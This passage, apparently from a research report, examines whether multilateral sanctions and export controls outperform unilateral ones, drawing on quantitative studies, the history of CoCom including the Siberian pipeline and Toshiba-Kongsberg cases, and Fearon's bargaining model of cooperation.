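The case fits Drezner's theory imperfectly. He expects pressure on members to build as a sanction continues, but Argentina left within days, which suggests it was hardly committed in the first place. Reagan's campaign promise also suggests the embargo was unpopular at home, so the United States might have ended it even if the other exporters had kept cooperating.

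### Newer data favour coalitions

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison using a version of the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data with 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that governments never carried out. They found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, as policymakers had assumed.

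Bapat and Morgan also tested three explanations for the earlier results and found support for one, which is based on the number of issues in dispute. Suppose Arvia and Belmora impose sanctions on Dorvia because it is building missiles and holding political prisoners. Arvia cares mostly about the missiles and Belmora mostly about the prisoners. If Dorvia frees the prisoners, Belmora loses interest and the coalition breaks up with the missiles still in place. If missiles were the only issue, Dorvia could not divide the coalition so easily. This theory predicts that coalitions do better than single states when they make one demand, but need an international organisation to hold them together when they make several.

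Walentek notes in *Instrumental or Symbolic?* that few multilateral sanctions in the data involved several issues, so a few coding errors could have produced this test's result. Sabatini and Isard (2025) report that some scholars and policymakers still worry that multiple or competing goals create unrealistic expectations of sanctions and make them less effective in the long run.

A larger version of the data supports the basic finding. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases. If success means that the target gave in at least partly, 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. This comparison does not adjust for other differences between the two groups.

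Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested how much such results depend on the other factors in the model. They took 18 factors that earlier researchers had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. They checked whether each factor kept the same sign and stayed significant regardless of which others were included. Two factors did so for threats, imposed sanctions and both together. Sanctions were more likely to succeed if they went through an international institution, and also if they imposed severe costs on the target. Having more than one sanctioning state had no systematic effect.

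This seems to conflict with the gap between 51% and 31%. The two results cover different periods, and Bapat and colleagues also counted negotiated settlements as successes, so measurement may explain part of the conflict. Coalitions may also succeed more often largely because they tend to work through institutions and impose higher costs. In that case, an extra member adds little unless it increases the pressure on the target or brings in an institution.

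The sensitivity analysis supports Drezner's view that institutions matter, but it cannot confirm his claim that ad hoc coalitions do worse than single states. That claim concerns how cooperation and institutional support interact, and Bapat and colleagues considered each factor only on its own. Their measure also records only whether there was more than one sender, while his distinguishes minor from significant cooperation. Researchers can now repeat such tests on more recent cases using the third release of *The Global Sanctions Data Base*. It has 1,325 cases up to 2022, a period that includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, and a new variable that separates unilateral from multilateral sanctions.

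### Do small organisations work better?

If organisations help by stopping their members from undermining sanctions, some should do this better than others. Bryan Early and Robert Spice expected small organisations to do better because large ones have more members to watch and more potential defectors to pay off. Members of a small organisation are also more likely to agree that sanctions are necessary. In *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions*, published in Cato Unbound, Early describes how they examined 164 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2002 to identify which outside states undermined the sanctions by trading extensively with the target.

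Five bodies imposed most of the sanctions by international organisations in this period. Early and Spice classed the European Union and the Arab League as small, and the United Nations and the regional organisations of the Americas and Africa as large. When either small organisation imposed sanctions, its members were much less likely to undermine them. Sanctions by the large organisations had no such effect. The result for the EU is striking because its members were otherwise more likely than other states to trade with sanctioned countries.

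The comparison includes only two small organisations, so it is hard to be sure that size is the reason. The EU can make binding law for its members and supervise how they apply it, which most international organisations cannot do. But the Arab League has no comparable powers, so legal authority does not explain both results. Early and Spice also measured trade with the target rather than concessions from it, so their finding concerns how well members comply, which is only one step towards success.

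### Does accepting a cost bring others in?

These studies compare coalitions that already exist. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin asked how a leading state gets others to join. According to Walentek's summary of the book, this can happen in three ways: the states' interests already coincide, they face a prisoner's dilemma and need an institution to help them cooperate, or a powerful state coerces them. In a sample of 99 sanctions, Martin found that international organisations played a crucial role and that cooperation increased with the cost of the sanctions.

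One interpretation of the finding about cost is that bearing a high cost makes the leading state's commitment credible. A government that stops its own firms from selling shows that it cares about more than taking its partners' business. It would also look foolish if it gave up quickly. Potential partners therefore have less reason to fear that they will be left to maintain the restriction alone. A leading state whose firms lose little cannot send this signal, however much it cares about the result.

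The correlation does not prove that partners respond to the signal. A state losing a lot of trade also has more reason to press others to share the burden, as in Martin's coercion route. Costly sanctions may also concern graver threats, which allies would want to resist anyway. Drezner's own regression found no significant relationship between the leading state's costs, as a share of its GNP, and the cooperation it obtained, and the estimated coefficient was slightly negative.

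Even if accepting costs attracts partners, it may not help win concessions. In Drezner's model, sanctions that cost the leading state more were associated with smaller concessions. Bapat and colleagues found no systematic effect.

A reputation for carrying out sanctions may also attract partners. Walentek found that multilateral sanctions were more likely when states had a record of complying with earlier ones and had spent longer together in the organisation that coordinated them. Both findings fit the idea that states cooperate more readily with predictable partners. But a good record does not solve the problem of a partner with a lot to lose. Early, quoted in the online notes *Sanctions Enforcement*, argues that US allies cooperate when it costs them little but use the alliance as cover for trade when the profits are high, which would make the allies whose support matters most the hardest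 to keep in a coalition.

### Which cases researchers count, and how

Governments do not choose at random between forming a coalition and acting alone. If they build coalitions mainly when the stakes are high, the target will often regard the same issue as vital. Coalitions will then fail more often even if they are the better tool. Drezner found no link between cooperation and measurable signs of a serious dispute, but he acknowledges that a state's resolve cannot be observed directly. However, he found more cooperation when another government was helping the target. His main model accounts for that help, but coalitions may also face harder cases in other ways.

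Easy cases can also drop out of the data because the target concedes before a government imposes sanctions. Suppose coalitions and single states each make 100 threats. The coalitions' threats are frightening enough that 60 targets concede at once. The other 40 are stubborn, and only 8 of them concede after the sanctions begin. Single states get 20 concessions from threats, and 24 of the remaining 80 targets concede after sanctions begin. In total, coalitions succeed 68 times and single states 44 times. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20% for coalitions and 30% for single states, and would wrongly conclude that single states achieve more.

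Concessions to threats are common enough to matter. When Morgan and colleagues counted negotiated settlements as successes, 45% of all successes came before the government imposed any sanctions. They may not fully explain the older results, though, because Bapat and colleagues analysed threats separately and still found no systematic effect of having several senders.

Selection can also make coalitions look better, because states may prefer to join sanctions that they expect to work. An international organisation usually acts only after enough of its members agree, so its support may reflect existing unity as well as strengthen it. Drezner notes that the United States took its 1999 campaign against Serbia to NATO because it might have failed to win a mandate in the UN Security Council. The coalition held together through three months of bombing. NATO may have helped to keep it together, but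 the United States had also picked the organisation whose members were more likely to agree.

The results also depend on how success is defined. In Morgan and colleagues' data, the success rate across all cases is 27% if success requires at least partial acquiescence and unknown outcomes count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and unknown outcomes are excluded. The way coalitions are coded can also affect the results. The data set sometimes treats the European Union as a single sender, so a sanction by all its members may not look multilateral.

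In the older data, the cooperation score reflects what states initially promised. The grain embargo therefore counts as an episode with relatively high cooperation, although every participant soon abandoned it. Drezner's negative coefficient describes what happened after states promised to cooperate without an organisation behind them. It can help a leading state decide whether to rely on such promises, but it does not measure how well an ad hoc coalition does when its members keep them.

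### From concessions to denial

In explaining why ad hoc coalitions fail, Drezner assumes that the target can wait. A target that waits out a sanction keeps its policy and gets its trade back later. An export control, however, denies the target something for as long as the control lasts. If a coalition withholds a machine for five years and then collapses, the target may have lost five years of the machine's output, unless it had stockpiled or found a substitute. Drezner's claim that cooperation without an organisation is worse than useless therefore does not apply to denial.

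His results on the target's costs are more relevant, and they favour coalitions even without an organisation. But share of GNP is a crude measure of denial. A country can lose 3% of its GNP to a general embargo and still obtain the few machines its weapons programme needs, whereas a control on those machines alone might barely affect GNP.

The TIES data are also a poor match for the purpose of an export control, which is to deny goods to the target. Morgan and colleagues define a sanction as an attempt to persuade the target to change its policies. "Deny strategic materials" is one of their fifteen possible issues, but 48% of all their cases are purely trade disputes. The cases with a known end lasted 2.4 years on average, and three quarters were over within 2.7 years, so they are little help in predicting whether a high-cost member will still be complying in the tenth year of a control.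 In the sensitivity analysis, sanctions that included export restrictions tended to succeed less often, but the analysis counted concessions or a settlement as success, not denial.

Early and Spice's work probably applies best to export controls, because continued trade with the target directly undermines denial. Selection bias is still a problem. Wei (2021) argues, in a working paper on arms cutoffs, that governments consider who might replace the lost supply before they decide to impose a sanction. If so, they will attempt denial mostly where they expect little backfilling, and the recorded cases will understate how much backfilling undermines denial.

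None of these data sets records which goods each member could have supplied. Counting senders gives the same weight to the only country that makes an essential machine and to a country that makes nothing the target wants. Both countries may matter in a sanction meant to express disapproval, but only the sole supplier matters in an export control.

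## What did the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc show?

CoCom ran the embargo on the Soviet bloc for 44 years, while most sanctions in the TIES data with a known end lasted less than three years. The embargo is therefore better evidence than those data on whether states with unequal losses can maintain a joint export control. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed on a framework in late 1949 and began work in Paris in January 1950. Most other NATO members and Japan joined within a few years, and CoCom had seventeen members by 1989.

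### A gentlemen's agreement

CoCom was not based on a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that the founders had ever written their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and secrecy protected them from opposition at home. West German officials thought a formal organization would probably collapse, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo and France would not acknowledge it in public.

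CoCom kept three lists. Members seldom argued about the munitions and atomic energy lists. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, such as computers and jet engines, in three grades. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items to Communist countries without CoCom's permission. They could sell a second group up to a set quantity, and a third group in any quantity as long as they reported each sale and tracked how the buyer used the item.

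Every decision had to be unanimous, so any one member could stop the others from adding an item or removing one. In 1987 the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* criticized the unanimity rule for removals. It warned that governments might claim to support controls they no longer believed in but enforce them weakly.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and any member could object. A government could override a refusal by claiming a national interest, but governments did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, they simply didn't submit awkward cases to CoCom.

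Each CoCom member enforced the rules under its own law. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), CoCom had a secretariat of about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. The United States employed 620 people in licensing, inspection and enforcement, while Norway's licensing office had six.

### Why did the allies comply?

Western Europe stood to lose more trade with the Soviet bloc than the United States did. In the early 1980s East-West trade made up 1.7% of US exports and 0.4% of US imports, but between 2% and 6% of the total trade of the larger European economies. These shares were still small, which made the embargo easier to bear. The United States also had its own, longer list of restricted exports, so its firms lost sales that European and Japanese firms could legally make.

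In the early years, US aid more than covered what the allies gave up. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Year | US economic aid to Western Europe | US military aid | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | none | 1.8 |
| 1951 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In 1949 aid was more than three times this trade, most of which CoCom still allowed, so aid was a very large side payment. By 1953 economic aid alone was smaller than the trade, and military aid made up the difference. Military aid was probably worse compensation for lost exports, since it didn't help the firms that had lost them.

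The Battle Act, a US law of 1951, required Washington to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, unless the president decided that ending the aid would harm US security. No president ever cut off aid to an ally. In the early years, the United States agreed to exceptions in CoCom because they gave the president grounds for continuing aid. The threat may have deterred some sales, or American officials may have avoided a confrontation. European governments had good reason to doubt the threat, because cutting off aid would have weakened allies that the United States was trying to strengthen against the Soviet Union.

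The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, then shrank as aid fell, to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. But the Korean War had also ended in 1953, and the allies were less afraid of a wider war. Both the fall in aid and the reduced fear of war made members less willing to bear the cost of the embargo, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

Cooperation continued after the aid had dwindled, so aid can't have been the only reason to comply. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would restrict military exports even without CoCom. The Japanese government also found the list a useful excuse when China asked for goods that Japan preferred not to sell. Some firms had a commercial reason for restraint, because a Soviet factory with the latest technology might become a competitor.

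US influence lasted longest where an ally depended most on the United States. In November 1962 Washington tried to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe by stopping allied sales of wide steel pipe. It went through NATO because it knew that Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not restrict their sales. West German firms lost their orders, yet the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

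### Who asked for exceptions?

Members approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, about a tenfold increase after inflation. The requests for four of those years were as follows.

| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Refused | US requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 0 |
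| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 0 |

Members withdrew the remaining requests or were still waiting for an answer. The United States made about two fifths of all requests, more than any other member, and had none refused. Yet it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977.

The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used exceptions to gain an unfair commercial advantage and found none. Allies suspected Washington of protecting its own exporters, but there are innocent explanations. Computers made up between half and two thirds of the value of approved exceptions from 1973 to 1977, and American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. The US government also screened its exporters' requests before sending them to Paris, which would have removed many of the weaker ones.

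The United States still gave its partners reasons for suspicion. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with a two-week extension if needed, and the United States broke these limits more than any other member. An ally waiting for an answer could not tell whether the delay came from slow paperwork or commercial rivalry. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the US firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. Europeans could accuse Washington of hypocrisy over such cases, and Americans could reply that Europeans profited from US restraint.

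The low refusal rate also makes the controls look looser than they were. In 1976 members withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. One or two large deals could account for most of the withdrawn money. Some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected an objection, and others because the buyer had lost interest. The United States accounted for only $1 million of the withdrawals, and nearly all the business that failed to get through the process that year was European, Japanese or Canadian.

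### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, at least eight Western European countries wanted to buy gas through a new pipeline from Siberia. European firms would supply much of the equipment, and European governments offered the Soviet Union cheap loans to pay for it. The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* put the interest rate on some of these loans at 7.8%, about half the market rate.

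President Reagan repeatedly urged the West German and French leaders to drop the project. His main argument, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), was that Moscow could threaten to cut off NATO members' gas in a crisis. But the Europeans' main energy goal was to depend less on the oil cartel OPEC, according to a 1982 US intelligence estimate cited by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

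The US position was awkward because Reagan had ended the grain embargo in April 1981, letting American farmers sell to the Soviet Union again. In December, after Poland's government declared martial law, he imposed sanctions on equipment for the pipeline, but the allies did not follow. In June 1982 he extended the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The United States was now ordering European firms to break contracts they had already signed. The Italian government, for example, had licensed the equipment sales in November 1981, before Poland declared martial law.

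The Spectator (1982) estimated that if Britain complied with the US order, it would lose 3,200 jobs and £134 million in contracts during a recession, and that West Germany, Italy and France would lose far more. European governments told their firms to ignore the order and deliver. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." A report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, said that by September a Soviet freighter in Scotland was loading equipment made by John Brown Engineering, and American officials were preparing narrower sanctions against the company.

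On 12 November, Reagan wrote to Thatcher and other leaders that he was lifting the sanctions (Reagan, 1982, *Reagan letter to Thatcher*). In public he presented this as part of a bargain. The allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources, tighten controls on strategic goods and coordinate their export credits. The bargain left existing contracts alone. It is much easier for a government to defend giving up possible future business than cancelling orders that already keep people employed.

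Even full compliance might not have achieved much. The Congressional Research Service (1982) concluded in a second report that the Soviet Union could build new pipelines without Western technology or credit. If so, Washington was asking its allies to bear a large and certain cost to delay the pipelines for an unknown length of time.

The request was harder to defend because Washington had dropped its restriction on grain sales, which hurt a large group of its own exporters, but kept the one that hurt its allies most. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the United States undermined its credibility by being unwilling to bear costs itself. Comparing grain with gas was not quite fair, because grain used up Soviet foreign currency and gas would earn it. American equipment makers also lost sales, and the head of the US Chamber of Commerce criticized the sanctions. But European ministers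 still had to explain to workers why they should lose their jobs when American farmers were selling grain to the Soviet Union again.

Unequal cost explains only part of the dispute. The West German government also thought that trade improved relations with the Soviet bloc, and the countries buying the gas wanted an alternative to OPEC. They would have lost those benefits even if the United States had compensated European firms for their lost contracts.

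Britain had its own gas in the North Sea and did not plan to buy any from Siberia, and Thatcher shared much of Reagan's hostility to the Soviet Union. Her government still refused to comply, so a wish for Soviet gas cannot have been the reason. Its reasons included the threat to British jobs and its objection to a foreign government giving orders to firms in Britain.

That second objection was more than a cover for commercial interests. The National Academies panel later met strong opposition to US controls on re-exports in every country it visited, and judged it out of proportion to the burden on companies at the time. A payment would do little to address such an objection, but Washington could have avoided much of it by letting each government impose the restriction under its own law.

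### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1980 a Soviet trading organization was looking for machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Wrubel writes that it knew it needed them because a spy ring led by the American John Walker had revealed how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise. CoCom's rules forbade selling such machines to the Soviet Union.

A small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines, each with nine independently controlled axes. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian arms firm, supplied the computers to guide them. The deal was worth about $17 million. In 1984 Toshiba Machine exported four more machines, with five axes each.

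The firms obtained export licences by claiming that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian site in Leningrad. Some of the equipment ended up in a naval shipyard nearby. No inspector at MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, questioned the application or noticed that the machine shipped was not the one on the licence. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check their purchases, and engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union to install them.

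Export inspectors did not uncover the sale. According to Japanese officials, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and wrote to CoCom when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. When the Japanese government began to investigate, Toshiba Machine employees filed more false reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that an inquiry commissioned by the parent company described burned records and silenced whistle-blowers. The public learned of the sale from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

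The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year and stopped C. Itoh, the trading company that handled the export, from selling machine tools there for three months. The chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. A court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, or about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explained that prosecutors could charge them only over later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for charges over the machines themselves had expired.

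Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. Other employees escaped prosecution because the two-year time limit had passed. The government proposed to extend the limit to ten years, increase its licensing staff by about half, and notify customs officers of planned exports so that they could check shipments.

Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban imports from both parent companies for two to five years. American firms that relied on Toshiba parts, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Xerox, lobbied against the ban. Once again, a penalty that would have hurt the country imposing it was softened. The law that Congress passed in 1988 banned imports from only the two subsidiaries and barred the parent companies from US government contracts,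 both for three years.

Enforcement in Japan did become stricter. The government raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five, lengthened the bans it could impose on exporters and planned to more than double its number of inspectors, to 80. It also began to pursue small cases. The National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) lists a trading company that sent computer memory to China labelled as its employees' personal belongings. The company was fined 200,000 yen, and the government barred it from exporting anything for a month.

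Unequal cost between governments explains little of this case. Norway bordered the Soviet Union, and Japan had a territorial dispute with it, so both had good reason to fear quieter Soviet submarines. The $17 million contract was tiny compared with either economy. American estimates of the cost of restoring the lost ability to detect submarines ranged from just over $10 billion to $30 billion. These may be too high, since Soviet engineers had also made progress on their own, but even the lowest is nearly 600 times the value of the contract. The Japanese government had no reason to want such a sale, but it had too few inspectors to stop a firm from making one.

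However, cost can also cause weak enforcement, because a government that spends more on inspectors loses sales to countries that don't, as in Bapat and Kwon's model. Japan hired more inspectors only after Congress threatened Toshiba's American sales, which were worth more than $2 billion a year. Japan could therefore have afforded stricter enforcement earlier but had not thought it worthwhile.

French sales probably contributed too. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. This would be a convenient excuse for Toshiba, but French officials did not deny the sale. They defended it, saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well. Once one supplier had broken the rules, a firm that obeyed them seemed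 to lose a sale without denying the Soviet Union anything.

### How well does the pessimistic account hold up?

Michael Mastanduno, who had written a history of CoCom, and Jennifer Lind drew three lessons from CoCom for controls on China: control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement; the target still obtains much of the technology; and partners quarrel even under favourable conditions.

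They give several reasons why lists grow. Civilian industry supports military power, so officials can always find another item that might help the target. In the 1970s the US Defense Department began to focus on manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, and in one report it worried that even commercial computers would prepare Soviet society to use advanced technology. Crises add pressure, as when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment and American politicians demanded tighter controls. Officials also fear blame for a harmful sale more than for a needless refusal, and in the 1980s they were still restricting personal computers that anybody could buy in a shop.

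CoCom's own list fits this account poorly. It shrank from 285 items in 1952 to 149 in 1976. In the 1980s members added machine tools, robotics and software but removed less powerful computers. The number of items is a crude measure, since members can widen a restriction by rewriting a single entry. Still, most of Lind and Mastanduno's examples of growth concern what the United States wanted. By the late 1980s the US list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. Because CoCom required unanimity, the other members could resist American proposals. The cost of the extra US controls fell largely on American exporters, who had to refuse sales that their foreign competitors could make.

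Enforcement varied over time rather than declining steadily. It loosened in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved and members approved more exceptions. After the invasion of Afghanistan, members agreed to allow no exceptions for Soviet purchases of items under the general embargo. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and several members later tightened their licensing. Fear of the Soviet Union seems to explain these changes better than CoCom's age does. But Toshiba Machine shipped its propeller machines between 1982 and 1984, while ministers were promising stricter controls, so agreement among governments did not ensure competent inspection.

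Strong evidence shows that the Soviet Union obtained Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal it. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. The US Defense Department later estimated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

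The embargo may still have caused delay. The Soviet Union would have needed fewer agents if it could have bought everything openly. The 75% is a share of what it obtained, and nobody knows how much more it wanted. Estimates of the lead are also unreliable. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, wrote that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The department later claimed a lead more than twice as long for about the same period.

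Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on the failures of the Soviet economy. Soviet managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. At one chemical plant, managers made their British suppliers specify how many times to turn a valve and in which direction. Both explanations could be right. A country that can't copy an imported machine has to keep importing, so inefficient Soviet factories may have made the embargo more effective. If the target country learns quickly, as Lind and Mastanduno believe China does, the same restrictions may delay it for less time.

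Their argument about quarrels has the best support. CoCom's members were mostly military allies facing a common threat, they did little trade with the target, and they had a permanent committee whose decisions applied to all of them at once. They still quarreled badly over the pipeline, but that dispute was over sanctions outside CoCom's agreed purpose, which Washington had imposed to punish Soviet conduct in Poland. The National Academies panel found no major quarrel over the principle of denying the Soviet Union military technology, and its members thought CoCom had become more reliable since 1980. Allies who defied the US order in 1982 kept working with the United States on a narrower embargo.

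CoCom's long life is weaker evidence that it worked. It closed in 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, without first losing the members that bore high costs. But its members may have stayed because it required fairly little of them. They traded little with the Soviet bloc, they could veto new restrictions, and CoCom refused few of their requests for exceptions. An embargo strict enough to deny the Soviet Union much more might have driven some of them out.

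## Does agreement on detail hold better than agreement on principle?

CoCom's members agreed on their lists item by item and kept the embargo going for 44 years. In January 1980 the other grain exporters made only a general promise to limit their sales and not exploit the US embargo, and Argentina abandoned it within days. Agreement on detail may therefore last longer. But governments may settle details only when they already expect to keep an agreement, in which case their existing commitment, more than the detail, would explain why it lasts.

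### Bargaining first, enforcing afterwards

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then they enforce the one they chose. Enforcement is the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In bargaining, every state prefers any of the agreements to none, but they disagree about which is best. Each therefore holds out, hoping the others will give way, and all go without the benefits of cooperation while they wait.

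Deciding where to draw a control line is a bargain of this kind. Suppose Arvia and Belmora are deciding how accurate a mirror-polishing machine must be before the ban on sales to Dorvia applies. Both prefer any of the lines below to no ban. The figures are invented and show lost sales in millions of dollars a year.

| The ban covers machines accurate to | Arvia's loss | Belmora's loss |
|---|---|---|
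| 3 nanometres or finer | 400 | 0 |
| 6 nanometres or finer | 400 | 300 |
| 10 nanometres or finer | 450 | 600 |

Moving the line from 3 to 6 nanometres costs Arvia nothing and Belmora's manufacturer $300 million, so Arvia's engineers will tend to find a 5-nanometre machine dangerous and Belmora's will tend to disagree. A promise to keep "advanced" machines from Dorvia avoids this dispute only because each government can decide what counts as advanced.

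Patient states have more reason to keep an agreement, but Fearon finds that they also bargain harder over its terms. Let cooperation be worth 1 a year in total, and let x and y be the first state's share under the deal it prefers and under the other deal. The states discount the future at a rate r, and going without an agreement costs them c₁ and c₂ a year. If they don't settle at once, the expected wait is

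(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, winning the argument is worth 20% more to a state than losing it, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest outcome the model allows, they settle within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 5%, the average wait doubles to two years. A patient government enjoys a better deal for longer and loses less by waiting for it, so the governments most likely to keep an agreement may also take the longest to reach one.

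States in the model also settle faster if they expect the gains from cooperation to end soon. Since export controls have no natural endpoint, their terms should be harder to settle than those of a brief sanction. A fixed review date would lower the stakes, because a government that lost the first argument could reopen it, but it would also give an unhappy member a convenient time to leave.

Hard bargaining can produce a deal that nobody can enforce. Suppose two states share gains of 1 a year from an agreement. Each could get 1.5 a year by cheating undetected and would lose 0.5 a year if the agreement collapsed. At a discount rate of 20%, Fearon's model implies that an even split survives if members detect cheating within about three and a half years. If one state gets only a fifth of the gains, they have to detect it within just over two years, because that state has less to lose by cheating.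 If that state would lose 1 a year from a collapse instead of 0.5, the limit rises to more than three years. A leading state that wins the argument over a threshold may therefore need better monitoring than one that compromises.

The result about delay depends on there being only two possible deals. Bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when states can offer any compromise, and governments can usually move a technical threshold in small steps. Fearon's evidence, which he calls preliminary, includes the world trade talks of the 1960s, in which the key concessions came just before the US negotiators' authority expired. This timing fits his account of states holding out, but it doesn't show that patient governments hold out longer than impatient ones.

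Fearon's model gives a reason to distrust a simple comparison of vague and detailed agreements. Governments that doubt they can enforce a deal have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so Fearon expects them to sign something vague for political effect or nothing at all. Vague agreements would then fail more often even if their vagueness didn't cause the failures.

### Which details matter?

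An agreed list of items leaves much undecided, and a member that wants to comply as little as possible can use those gaps.

| Detail | What can happen if members leave it open |
|---|---|
| Items and parameters | A government draws the line just above its own firm's best-selling model |
| End users | One member refuses a buyer and another supplies the buyer's subsidiary |
| Servicing | Engineers keep machines running that nobody may now sell |
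| Licensing policy | One member refuses nearly every application and another approves most of them |
| Start dates | The target stocks up from whichever member acts last |
| Penalties | Firms treat a small fine as a cost of doing business |
| Data sharing | Members can't compare sales, so they notice a breach late |
| Revision | The line stays where it is while technology or prices move |

When the Netherlands and Japan joined the US controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, they agreed to restrict listed machines but left much of the rest of this table open. An exact list can achieve little alone, as another Japanese case shows. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and certain other chemicals to South Korea. CSIS, citing a World Bank analysis, reports that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea.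 This was legal because the rule specified the chemicals but did not cover production abroad.

A precise rule also needs to cover something that inspectors can check. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) discusses the rules against oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978 these limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges were many times the limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect. Port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both rules were exact, but the second covered equipment that officials could inspect in port, and the penalty was large enough to deter violations.

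The naval limits of the 1920s capped warship tonnage but lacked effective inspection. The Japanese cruiser Atago was 20% larger than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. For export controls, the difficulty of inspection favours rules about large machines over rules about what a buyer does with them, because officials can count the lithography machines that leave a country much more easily than they can find out which chips a foreign factory makes.

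### Precise, binding and supervised

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three features of an agreement. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how far they let a third party, such as a court, interpret the rule and settle disputes. Each can be high while the others are low. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise, but its signatories stated that it wasn't legally binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general.

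A precise rule is also not necessarily a strict one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down, while an exact limit of 55 will not. An exact rule can also weaken a restriction by defining its exceptions and loopholes.

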